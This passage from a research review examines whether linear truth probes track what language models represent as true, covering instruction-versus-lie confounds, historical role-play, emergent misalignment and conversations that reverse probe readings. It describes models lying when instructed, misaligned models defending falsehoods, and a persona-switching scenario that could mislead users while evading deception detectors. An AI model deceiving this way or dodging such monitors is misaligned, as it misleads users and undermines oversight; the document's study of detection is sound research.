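Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information, and use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the residual stream and counted truthful answers to rivals. In the instructed Gemma at layer 32, on trials with a secret bit of 1, pushing along the ally-trained direction varied the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93%. The mixed-fit direction, though a better measure of truth, varied it only from 37% to 52%. In the reward-trained Gemma, the mixed-fit direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. Even the larger effect might arise only because the same push on every trial favours the answer "1".

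Smith and Chughtai (2025) ask whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive or is just following instructions in a fictional context. If it is just following instructions, the results may not carry over to models that deceive without being asked.

### The instruction or the lie?

Deception probes have a similar weakness when researchers train them on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The training label records which instruction the prompt contained, and the researcher hopes that it also marks when the model lies. Jayabahu worked out how often the two labels agree. If the model lies at a rate *d*_H under the honest instruction and *d*_D under the deceptive one, and each instruction accounts for half the trials, the labels agree on a fraction

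½[(1 − *d*_H) + *d*_D]

of them. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5%. For an obedient Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 0% and 100% and the labels agreed every time, so those trials offered no way to tell a lie detector from an instruction detector.

A model told to lie sometimes answers truthfully instead. These trials can show whether a probe detects lies or only the instruction to lie, because a lie detector should separate the truthful answers from the lies. Jayabahu wrote five versions of the instruction for Gemma, trained a probe on four at a time and tested it on the fifth. Only two versions produced enough disobedience for a test. At the last layer, the AUROC for separating lies from truthful answers was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. In a separate check, Jayabahu replaced the model's reply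 with text that stated no value and so contained no lie. The probe still distinguished deceptive instructions from non-deceptive ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and wordings.

### Checking a claim that truth has flipped

These experiments suggest several checks to make before accepting that a prompt or other steering has reversed what a model represents as true.

1. **Look at what the probe was trained on.** If every training example called for a truthful answer, an AUROC near 0 on lies is just what an answer-reading probe would give. Reversals also turn up when probes simply meet unfamiliar data. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that each of five linear probes reversed on at least one dataset unlike its training data. Scores below 0.5 after reward training on code need the same caution, although Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused them.

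2. **Ask for frozen and refitted scores, and separate the ranking from the cut-off.** *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) does this for models that learn from rewards to bluff on problems whose answer they can't derive. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, a frozen probe gave underivable problems average scores of +2 to +13, above its cut-off of zero, so it tended to label them derivable. Truly derivable problems averaged +22 to +27. The cut-off had stopped working, but the two groups were still far apart.

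3. **Split the model's error rate by the true answer.** An overall rate of 50% can hide a model that says the same thing every time, as Mistral did.

4. **Compare prompts that share the same words but call for different answers.** Otherwise, a feature that responds to the word "dishonest" can pass for a change in how the model represents facts.

5. **Plot every layer.** In the reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 1.000 at layers 10 to 13, 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and 0.056 at layer 32. A paper that reported only one of these layers could claim either that truth survived or that it had flipped.

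6. **Confirm that an intervention did what it was meant to do.** When Jayabahu deleted a truth direction from a model's activations and its behaviour didn't change, the model might have seemed not to use the secret bit. But a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from the activations that remained, so the unchanged behaviour revealed nothing about whether the model needed it.

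## Does playing a character change what the model represents as true?

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, even though nobody told it to lie. In another conversation, the same model will explain that the aether doesn't exist. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that everything a chatbot says is role-play of this kind. The model continues a text in which one speaker is described, for example as a "helpful assistant", by producing what such a speaker would plausibly say. On their account, the model has no beliefs of its own and doesn't settle on one character. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot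 may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways for a chatbot to give false information. It can make things up, and its answer then varies widely when the user regenerates it. It can play an honest character while its weights hold wrong information, as when a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. Or it can play a deceiver, such as a car dealer who misleads each buyer about whatever that buyer doesn't know.

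The role-played Darwin fits none of these cases, because the character believes the aether claim but the model's weights contain the correct information. If the model still represents the claim as false, the claim counts as a lie under the definition used so far, even though the character is sincere.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. The underlying network might have goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might be a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. In between, a simple mechanism could choose between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them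 has.

Their example of the intermediate case has two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would mislead users just as well, but a detector that looks for a deceiving character would find nothing, because Bob doesn't know the answer and so isn't lying. A truth probe might still work if the switch to Bob leaves the model's representation of the 2024 results intact.

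In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) proposed that models learn to represent truth because their training text comes from truthful and untruthful groups of speakers, each with recognisable features. They found that a probe could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model generated it, and that training on one set of facts made a model more truthful on other topics. If a truth direction marks a type of speaker, having the model play a different character should change the reading along that direction.

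### Fifteen figures from the past

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical characters, because it is fairly clear what they would have believed. They used ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. These are the four main categories, with examples for Darwin:

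| | The character would accept it | The character would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | *Era-believed*: the luminiferous aether transmits light | *Era-false*: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | *Era-true*: species evolve by natural selection | *Era-disbelieved*: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false claims, which are all false and cover similar topics. If role-play changes only the output, the model's truth scores for both should barely change. If the model takes on the character's view of the world, the scores for era-believed claims should rise towards those for true claims.

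Sturgeon and colleagues changed the model in five ways.

- A prompt described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the conversation, evoked the character without naming it.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers given in character.
- Open Character Training is a longer procedure, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed to shape the personality of AI assistants. It starts from a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. A second model answers questions in line with that description, and the first model learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. It then trains on descriptions of itself that it has written as the character.
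- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice. These models had no historical character to play.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the team repeated the key experiments on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They first checked that the model had taken on the character. With the prompt, Llama answered every question about its identity in character, and judges rated how well its general outlook fit the character at 59 out of 100. With persona fine-tuning, it answered 98% of the identity questions in character and its outlook was rated 87. With 32 biographical facts, the figures were only 50% and 30, and the model never took on some of the more obscure characters. Any lack of internal change in that condition is therefore weaker evidence about role-play, since the model was often not playing the character.

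### The aether claim on a scale from false to true

The truth probes were logistic regressions trained on simple true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each test statement in the user's turn and read the residual stream at its last token. The probe therefore measures how the model, while in character, represents a user's claim. Placing the statement in the model's own turn gave similar results.

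The researchers compared models on the calibrated scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The example below shows how this could work for the aether claim. Its raw scores are invented, but its results match the reported averages in Llama for claims that people of the era believed.

Before any training, suppose the probe gives the false calibration statements an average of −4, the true ones an average of +6, and the aether claim −0.2. The claim's calibrated score is

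(−0.2 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 3.8 / 10 = 0.38.

Persona fine-tuning then changes the weights, so the researchers fit a new probe to the trained model. Its averages are −5 and +5, and the aether claim now gets −0.7, which gives

(−0.7 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 4.3 / 10 = 0.43.

The raw score fell by 0.5, but the claim's calibrated score rose by 0.05, from 0.38 before the Darwin training to 0.43. That is still on the false side of the midpoint, while era-true claims average 0.86. Most of the 0.43 was there before the training, because superseded theories sound more plausible than the blunt falsehoods that set the zero of the scale.

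### Three kinds of training compared

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour in two ways, adapting tests that other researchers had designed for implanted facts. In the first, they wrote a false claim into the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model then decided whether the tested model stood by the claim. In the second, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge decided whether the tested model had reasoned as if the claim were true.

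These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift in truth score | What the shift measures | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Lift of era-believed claims | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | Lift of era-believed claims minus lift of era-false claims | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Lift of claims that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators | 56% | 82% |

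Qwen 3 8B showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts. Persona fine-tuning gave a shift of +0.04, with 17% of claims defended and 26% used in reasoning. Character training gave a shift of +0.09, with 42% of claims defended and 54% used in reasoning. Emergent misalignment gave a shift of +0.15, with 43% of claims defended.

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes little beyond what the model says, that emergent misalignment changes its representation of truth, and that character training lies in between. The table supports the first conclusion best. The other two are harder to establish because the shifts in the three rows measure different things. The +0.12 for character training is a difference between two lifts, measured at layer 30, whereas the +0.28 is a single lift at layer 56. The rows also cover different claims. The misaligned model was not asked about the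 aether, and its defence and reasoning rates pool 13 categories of statement, from Holocaust denial to false claims about capital cities.

A fairer comparison between the two kinds of character training uses the same measure at layer 56. There, Open Character Training raised era-believed claims relative to era-false ones by 0.20, and all 15 personas showed the effect. For persona fine-tuning, the difference was close to zero.

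### A protection gap between two false claims

Sturgeon and colleagues define the protection gap as the change in the score of era-believed claims minus that of era-false ones. With a frozen probe at layer 56, the gap in raw units was +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.86 for the prompt, +0.56 for Open Character Training and +0.46 for 32 biographical facts. It was positive for nearly every persona under every method.

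A positive gap doesn't require the model to represent any era-believed claim as true, or even as truer than before. At layer 30, for which the team reported changes by category, the prompt lowered the average score of era-believed claims by 0.91 and that of era-false claims by 1.88, so the gap was +0.97. Simple facts that are true in any era fell even further, by 2.38. The prompt lowered all the scores, so "protection" here means that the score of one false claim (that the aether exists) fell less than that of another (that the Sun orbits the Earth).

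Raw units also make the gaps look larger than they are. The +0.56 for Open Character Training is only +0.04 on the calibrated scale, and by the same conversion, the +0.93 for persona fine-tuning is about +0.07. The fine-tuned model was also run with its persona prompt, which alone gave +0.86, so the training itself may have contributed very little.

In another control, the researchers replaced a character's 32 facts with facts about the other historical figures. Llama's gap at layer 30 fell from +0.88 to +0.67, about three quarters of its original size. Neutral encyclopedia-style facts still gave a gap of +0.33 to +0.36. These results suggest that much of the effect is a response to a historical setting rather than to Darwin's particular beliefs. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

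The choice of probe can reverse the ranking of the methods. In both models, persona fine-tuning produced a larger gap than Open Character Training with frozen probes, but a smaller one with refitted probes. The conclusion that Open Character Training goes deeper therefore depends on trusting the refitted probes.

### How far the truth direction rotates

The argument for refitting the probe is that the truth direction rotates. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this rotation by the cosine between the old and new probes.

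| Model | Training | Layer | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Persona fine-tuning | 30 | 0.97 | 14° |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Persona fine-tuning | 56 | 0.82 | 35° |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 | 55° |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open Character Training | 56 | 0.40 | 66° |
| Qwen 3 8B | Emergent misalignment | 24 | 0.49 | 61° |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Emergent misalignment | 32 | 0.35 | 70° |

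Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the "near-perfect stability" of the direction under persona fine-tuning (0.97) with its lower stability under emergent misalignment (0.58), and take this as a sign that only emergent misalignment reshapes the model's worldview. But the two figures come from different layers. At layer 56, persona fine-tuning also rotates the direction by a fair amount, and Open Character Training rotates it more than emergent misalignment does, even though they regard it as the shallower change. Rotation is therefore a poor guide to how deeply a model has adopted a belief.

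Another problem with layer 30 is that the original probe failed there on text in a chat format. The researchers trained the probe on bare sentences but applied it to sentences inside a chat format. When they tested it on ordinary true and false statements in that format, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. They give this as their reason for reading Llama at layer 56. The changes by category, the biography controls and the +0.12 for character training all come from layer 30, so they deserve less weight.

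The gap for Open Character Training at layer 56 has better support, but its size depends on the probe: it was +0.20 with a refitted probe and +0.04 with the frozen one. The refitted probe might have learned to recognise topics a historical character would endorse, so the team found the direction that best separates era-believed from era-false claims and removed it from the activations. After that, 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen. In a separate check on Llama, the removed direction was almost exactly at right angles to the original truth direction. Topic alone therefore doesn't explain the gap.

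The team also kept the old direction but recalculated the 0 and 1 of the scale from the trained model, which raised Llama's gap from +0.04 to +0.39. They conclude that the shift lies along the original truth direction and that the frozen scale had hidden it. Character training may have moved the aether towards the true statements, but it also seems to have brought true and false statements much closer together along that direction. If the era-believed and era-false claims scored equally before training, as they nearly did, true and false statements must now lie only about a tenth as far apart, which makes a small difference look large on the recalculated scale.

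### Standing by a claim in character

The behavioural tests avoid the problems of calibration, but they have to distinguish belief from a good performance. In an exchange from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of the work, the model fine-tuned as Darwin states that the aether carries light. When the user objects, the model stays in character but gives up the claim, saying that he is "no physicist" and should not have spoken with such certainty.

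That could mean the model doesn't believe in the aether, or it could be good acting, because the persona prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. The other statements help decide between these explanations. Persona-tuned models defended era-true claims 65% of the time, era-believed claims 14% and era-false claims 0.5%. If modesty were the whole explanation, the models should have backed down about as readily on natural selection as on the aether. The character has some effect on what the model defends, but the truth of the claim has a much larger one.

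The behavioural results for Open Character Training are harder to interpret. Those models defended 62% of era-believed claims and 13.5% of era-false ones, so the effect is selective. But they too had a persona prompt during the test, and a committed actor playing Darwin would also defend the aether and reason from it. We'd expect the high rates whether the training changed the models' beliefs or only improved their acting.

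A model that has adopted the worldview of 1882 should represent the aether as more true and era-disbelieved truths, such as continental drift, as less true. With refitted probes at layer 56, Open Character Training lowered the scores of era-disbelieved truths by 0.15 relative to era-true ones, while persona fine-tuning had almost no effect. The character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. However, the frozen probe didn't show the drop, and the topics in these two categories were not closely matched.

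These results bear on the switch from Alice to Bob. If the switch works like a prompt or light fine-tuning, the model should go on representing facts that Bob doesn't know as true, and a truth probe could reveal that the information is there. Deeper character training might weaken that signal. (Prompts aren't always so harmless: Lampinen and colleagues found role-played conversations that reverse a probe's reading.)

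Probe scores and behaviour agree to some extent. Across 1,800 pairs of persona and statement, the persona-tuned models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation within personas averaged 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether a model defends a claim and can't show whether it will defend a particular one. Some claims may also be more plausible than others, which would raise both the score and the rate of defence. When the researchers used the change in score during training instead, the correlation was 0.15. They measured both correlations at layer 30, where the probe has trouble with the chat format, which could have weakened or distorted the link.

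### Emergent misalignment and the truth reading

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

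The persona selection model offers an explanation of emergent misalignment. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. Marks and colleagues point out that the broad misalignment disappears when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, even though the code in the training data is the same. Writing insecure code on request is only evidence of following instructions. On this view, emergent misalignment is a change of character, as role-play is. This conflicts with Sturgeon and colleagues' suggestion that role-play selects a persona while emergent misalignment partly reshapes a worldview.

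Sturgeon and colleagues studied three misaligned models and measured truth scores for false statements in 13 categories. The models gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 13% of open-ended questions. In Llama, scores rose by 0.29 for denial of historical atrocities, 0.27 for praise of their perpetrators, 0.16 for conspiracy theories, and 0.01 for each of two sets of plain factual errors. Scores for historical denial rose the most in all three models. It is less clear what a truth probe measures in some other categories, which contain moral claims such as that promises to friends don't matter.

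Rotation doesn't account for the rise. With the original model's probe and scale, the lift for historical denial in Llama was +0.48, compared with +0.29 with the refitted probe, and both other models showed the same pattern. Steering seems to combine two of the four possible effects set out earlier, rotating the truth direction and moving some false statements towards the true side of the old direction. However, the researchers reported lifts from the original probe only for the two historical categories, not for the factual controls, so a general upward shift of all scores could account for part of the lift.

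Another possible explanation is the amount of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 examples, and the medical dataset has 7,049. The team therefore trained a model on Ada Lovelace's character with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned models:

| Training examples | Model | Lift, Lovelace | Lift, misaligned | Defended, Lovelace | Defended, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
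| 4,000 | Qwen 3 8B | +0.07 | +0.03 | 10% | 41% |
| 4,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.18 | 2% | 49% |
| 7,049 | Qwen 3 8B | −0.05 | +0.29 | 10% | 33% |
| 7,049 | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.17 | +0.44 | 3% | 46% |

The difference in behaviour is large in every row. The difference in truth scores is less consistent. The Lovelace model had the higher lift in the first row, though Sturgeon and colleagues regard that as noise. The lifts also vary considerably between runs. With the same number of examples, the misaligned Llama reached +0.44 here and +0.28 in the main experiment. The control covers only one character and doesn't include Open Character Training, the closest rival to emergent misalignment in the behavioural tests.

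To check whether the effect depends on medical advice, the researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure code. The model was then misaligned 1.3% of the time, compared with 12.6% after training on medical advice. Historical denial still rose by 0.23, compared with 0.41 for medical advice. But statements in favour of AI dominance over humans fell by 0.36, whereas medical advice had barely moved them, and statements in favour of betrayal fell by 0.31, whereas medical advice had slightly raised them. Both datasets therefore shifted statements about atrocities in the same direction, but they didn't produce a common worldview.

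The behavioural tests pose the most serious problem for the idea that the models' beliefs changed. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", whose truth scores had hardly changed. Across the 13 categories, the lift in truth score had no statistically significant link with how often the models defended the claims, and no link with reasoning from them. Within categories, the correlation between a statement's truth score and its defence was −0.05. The misaligned Llama also defended falsehoods more often than true statements (56% against 35%), so it wasn't simply refusing to back down. Training on confident bad advice may have taught the models to insist on false answers. The higher truth scores for atrocity denial need a separate explanation.

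### Changed beliefs or a dishonest character?

A malicious character could deny an atrocity because it holds false beliefs about history, or it could know the facts and lie. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a model can act like the second kind of character. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the most wrong mathematics, over 60% were. The trained models gave wrong answers when asked directly, but still gave the right answer a higher probability when they had to choose between a right and a wrong one.

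However, the more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly a truth probe on these models separated those answers from true ones. From the probe alone, a researcher might have concluded that the models had come to believe their errors, but their multiple-choice answers still favoured the truth. The rise in truth scores that Sturgeon and colleagues found for atrocity denial could have a similar explanation, and a multiple-choice test on the same statements would help to check this.

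In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained separate models, each on one false fact about one of 12 recent events. They produced two sets of training answers for each fact. For the first, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on that set, misalignment was greatest where the probe still scored the true version well above the false one, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. The team concludes that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert things it doesn't believe.

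In the first experiment, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe separated true from false least well, but in the second, they were those in which it separated them best. The first experiment supports the team's conclusion only if one trusts the multiple-choice answers over the probe, while the second relies on the probe. The finding that misalignment increases with wrongness also differs from the GPT-4o result, where subtle errors did slightly more damage. Still, the comparison of two ways to teach the same falsehood is good evidence that a model can become emergently misaligned without adopting the false belief it was taught.

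Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed facts from the training data, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed historical and moral claims that the medical advice never mentioned, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A model could represent the medical facts correctly while learning to play someone who gives bad advice, and also assign higher truth scores to the kinds of claims such a person might make.

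Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a change of character is the right explanation. They measured how far each test question lies from the average training example in the original model's activations. After training, the more distant a question was, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the model had become evil in general, distance should have mattered much less. When the team prompted four models to act evil without training them, the correlation averaged only −0.08, although in one of them, Olmo, it was −0.66. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing the content also cut misalignment by about half on average. A malicious character or a new worldview shouldn't depend so heavily on format.

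The effect may also be easy to undo. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. During training, the model's internal representations drifted back and forth regardless of whether its behaviour was improving or worsening, and the study suggests that part of the effect may come from quirks of the datasets. A further test could track the truth scores of atrocity claims while the misalignment is reversed with a few examples of good medical advice, which contain nothing about history. If the scores fell back, that would point to a temporary change of character. If the model behaved well again while the scores stayed high, the training would have left a more lasting change in what it represents as true.

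## Why do some conversations reverse the model's reading of what is factual?

Prompting a model to play Darwin barely changes its truth scores, but some conversations reverse them. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fed scripted chats to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and applied a truth probe at each stage. By the end of a chat in which the chatbot came to call itself a god, the probe scored false answers about the chat's subject as more factual than true ones.

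### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes–no questions and reword each one so that the opposite answer was true. They removed ambiguous questions by hand, keeping "Yes" and "No" answers balanced. The generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity, for example whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space or whether Gemma is a large language model. Other questions concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

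For each question, the researchers put "Yes" in the model's own turn in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the residual stream at that word. This gave them a reading for both answers, including the one the model wouldn't have chosen. They trained the probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

Let φ(*q*, *a*) be the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, with *a*⁺ the factual answer and *a*⁻ the other one. The margin for a set of questions is

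margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the order has reversed. Here is an invented example with two questions, where "No" counts as the factual answer to both:

| Question | "No" before | "Yes" before | Difference | "No" after | "Yes" after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | 3 | −2 | 5 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
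| Do you experience qualia? | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The total margin falls from 7 to 2 but stays positive, even though the second question has reversed. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting separate margins for generic questions and topic questions. Like AUROC, the margin does not reflect a drop that both answers share, such as the one here that leaves both answers about qualia below zero. In the real conversation about consciousness, all the scores similarly fell somewhat, and the order of the answers also reversed.

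### Opposite day

The researchers trained the first version of the probe only on questions with no conversation before them, then tested it after a short script. In the script, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply is itself an opposite, saying that today is not opposite day and that it won't give opposite answers. In the two examples that follow, the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After the announcement alone, the probe was much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers to new questions. With the examples added, it rated the non-factual answers as more factual than the factual ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared, with more noise, in another model, Qwen3 14B.

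Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Without a special prompt, that answer is always the true one, so the original training data could not distinguish the two. The team therefore added an opposite-day copy of each generic question to the training data and kept the labels factual. A probe that followed only the expected answer would get these copies wrong.

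Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar weakness and remedy in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then gave it true and false statements. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each one, but it might not work in situations missing from its training data.

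### Chakras and consciousness

The first long conversation was a published exchange about whether the chatbot is conscious. Another language model wrote the second for the experiment. In it, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends by describing itself as a god. The team inserted Gemma's name into both conversations and replayed the text as though Gemma had written it.

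Even the probe trained with opposite-day examples reversed on the topic questions in both conversations, while its margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
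| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The fall from 90% to 63% on identity questions after the chakra conversation suggests that the effect extends beyond chakras to what the model says about itself. General knowledge was much less affected.

These false answers are not clearly lies by the definition used so far, because the probe's reading changed along with the answers. A detector that checks for a conflict between the reading and the answers would find none.

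The probe's reading of generic facts stayed stable partly because the team chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, including questions asked after the conversations. That can't explain the whole contrast, because topic questions scored worse than generic ones at every layer where the probe worked, from about a third of the way through the model onward.

### Whose part the model is playing

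The reading reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, repeating the user's messages with small adjustments, so the reversal doesn't depend on replaying someone else's words. In another script, where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the reading began to swing back and forth after a few turns, depending on which part Gemma was playing. If what the model represents as true had changed lastingly, the reading shouldn't swing with every message.

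One more exchange could also undo part of the change. At the end of the chakra conversation, the user tells the model it has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies. In the scripted reply, the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions then rose substantially but didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

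Stories presented as fiction had far less effect than the conversations did. In each case, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the reading. One about a conscious language model, also called Gemma, changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. False claims in the model's own turn are therefore not always enough to reverse the reading, although this comparison rests on two stories. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which they distinguish from a more basic change in its knowledge or beliefs.

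The effect was smaller in smaller models, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smallest model follows long conversations less well. Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with, so the team couldn't test whether a conversation reversed its reading. The evidence from long conversations therefore comes from one family of models.

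The label-free method of Burns and colleagues did not give more stable readings. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly without a conversation. After the conversations, these probes often did worse than chance on the topic questions, and often on generic questions too.

The effect of steering could also reverse. With no earlier conversation, steering Gemma along a direction found at the token before the answer made it say "Yes" more often. The same steering made it say "No" more often after the chakra conversation, but still made it say "Yes" more often after the consciousness conversation. This direction comes from a different token than the truth probe uses, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemma uses the signal that the probe detects.

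### Opinions that shift as the context grows

Models can also change their stated views without anyone giving them a character to play. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. Some models debated another model or faced ten rounds of persuasion about moral dilemmas and safety queries. Others read political texts or researched political topics on the web. This is how often their stated position changed:

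| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The models' actions changed too. In tasks where the choice of tool implied a position, GPT-5 switched sides 40.6% of the time after a debate. Under persuasion, stated views shifted mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation continued.

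Geng and colleagues then masked the sentences most relevant to each question in the reading material. The effect was inconsistent, and with 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. They conclude that a text's broad framing matters more than specific information on the topic. But the relevant sentences on their own also changed 77% to 90% of Grok 4's answers after conservative texts. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text may have been enough to change the answers, and a long book may express the same outlook in many sentences that the masking missed.

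Geng and colleagues' experiments show that Lampinen and colleagues' conversations are an extreme case of something common. But the experiments provide little evidence about how models represent facts internally, because the questions concerned values and politics, and Geng and colleagues didn't measure activations. For the safety queries, a change of "belief" could just mean that a model agreed to a request it had previously refused.

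### Why does a persona prompt have so little effect?

Sturgeon and colleagues found that models prompted to play historical figures still gave the figures' false beliefs low truth scores. Their experiment differs from the conversation study in several ways at once:

| | Historical personas | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Where the probe reads | End of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn |
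| Claims tested | Mainly science and history | Chakras and the model's consciousness |
| Probe's training data | Bare sentences | Questions in chat format, with and without the opposite-day prompt |
| How the role arises | A prompt names and describes it | The model's earlier replies build it up |

Size is an unlikely explanation. The larger Gemma models changed more, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama barely changed.

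A model playing Darwin need not treat a statement about the aether in the user's turn as Darwin's opinion, whereas a "Yes" in the model's own turn is Darwin's answer. The argument between two copies shows that the speaker can matter, since the reading changed with the part Gemma was playing. Sturgeon and colleagues say that moving the statement to the model's turn made no significant difference, but the appendix they cite compares old and retrained probes and gives no results for statements in the model's turn.

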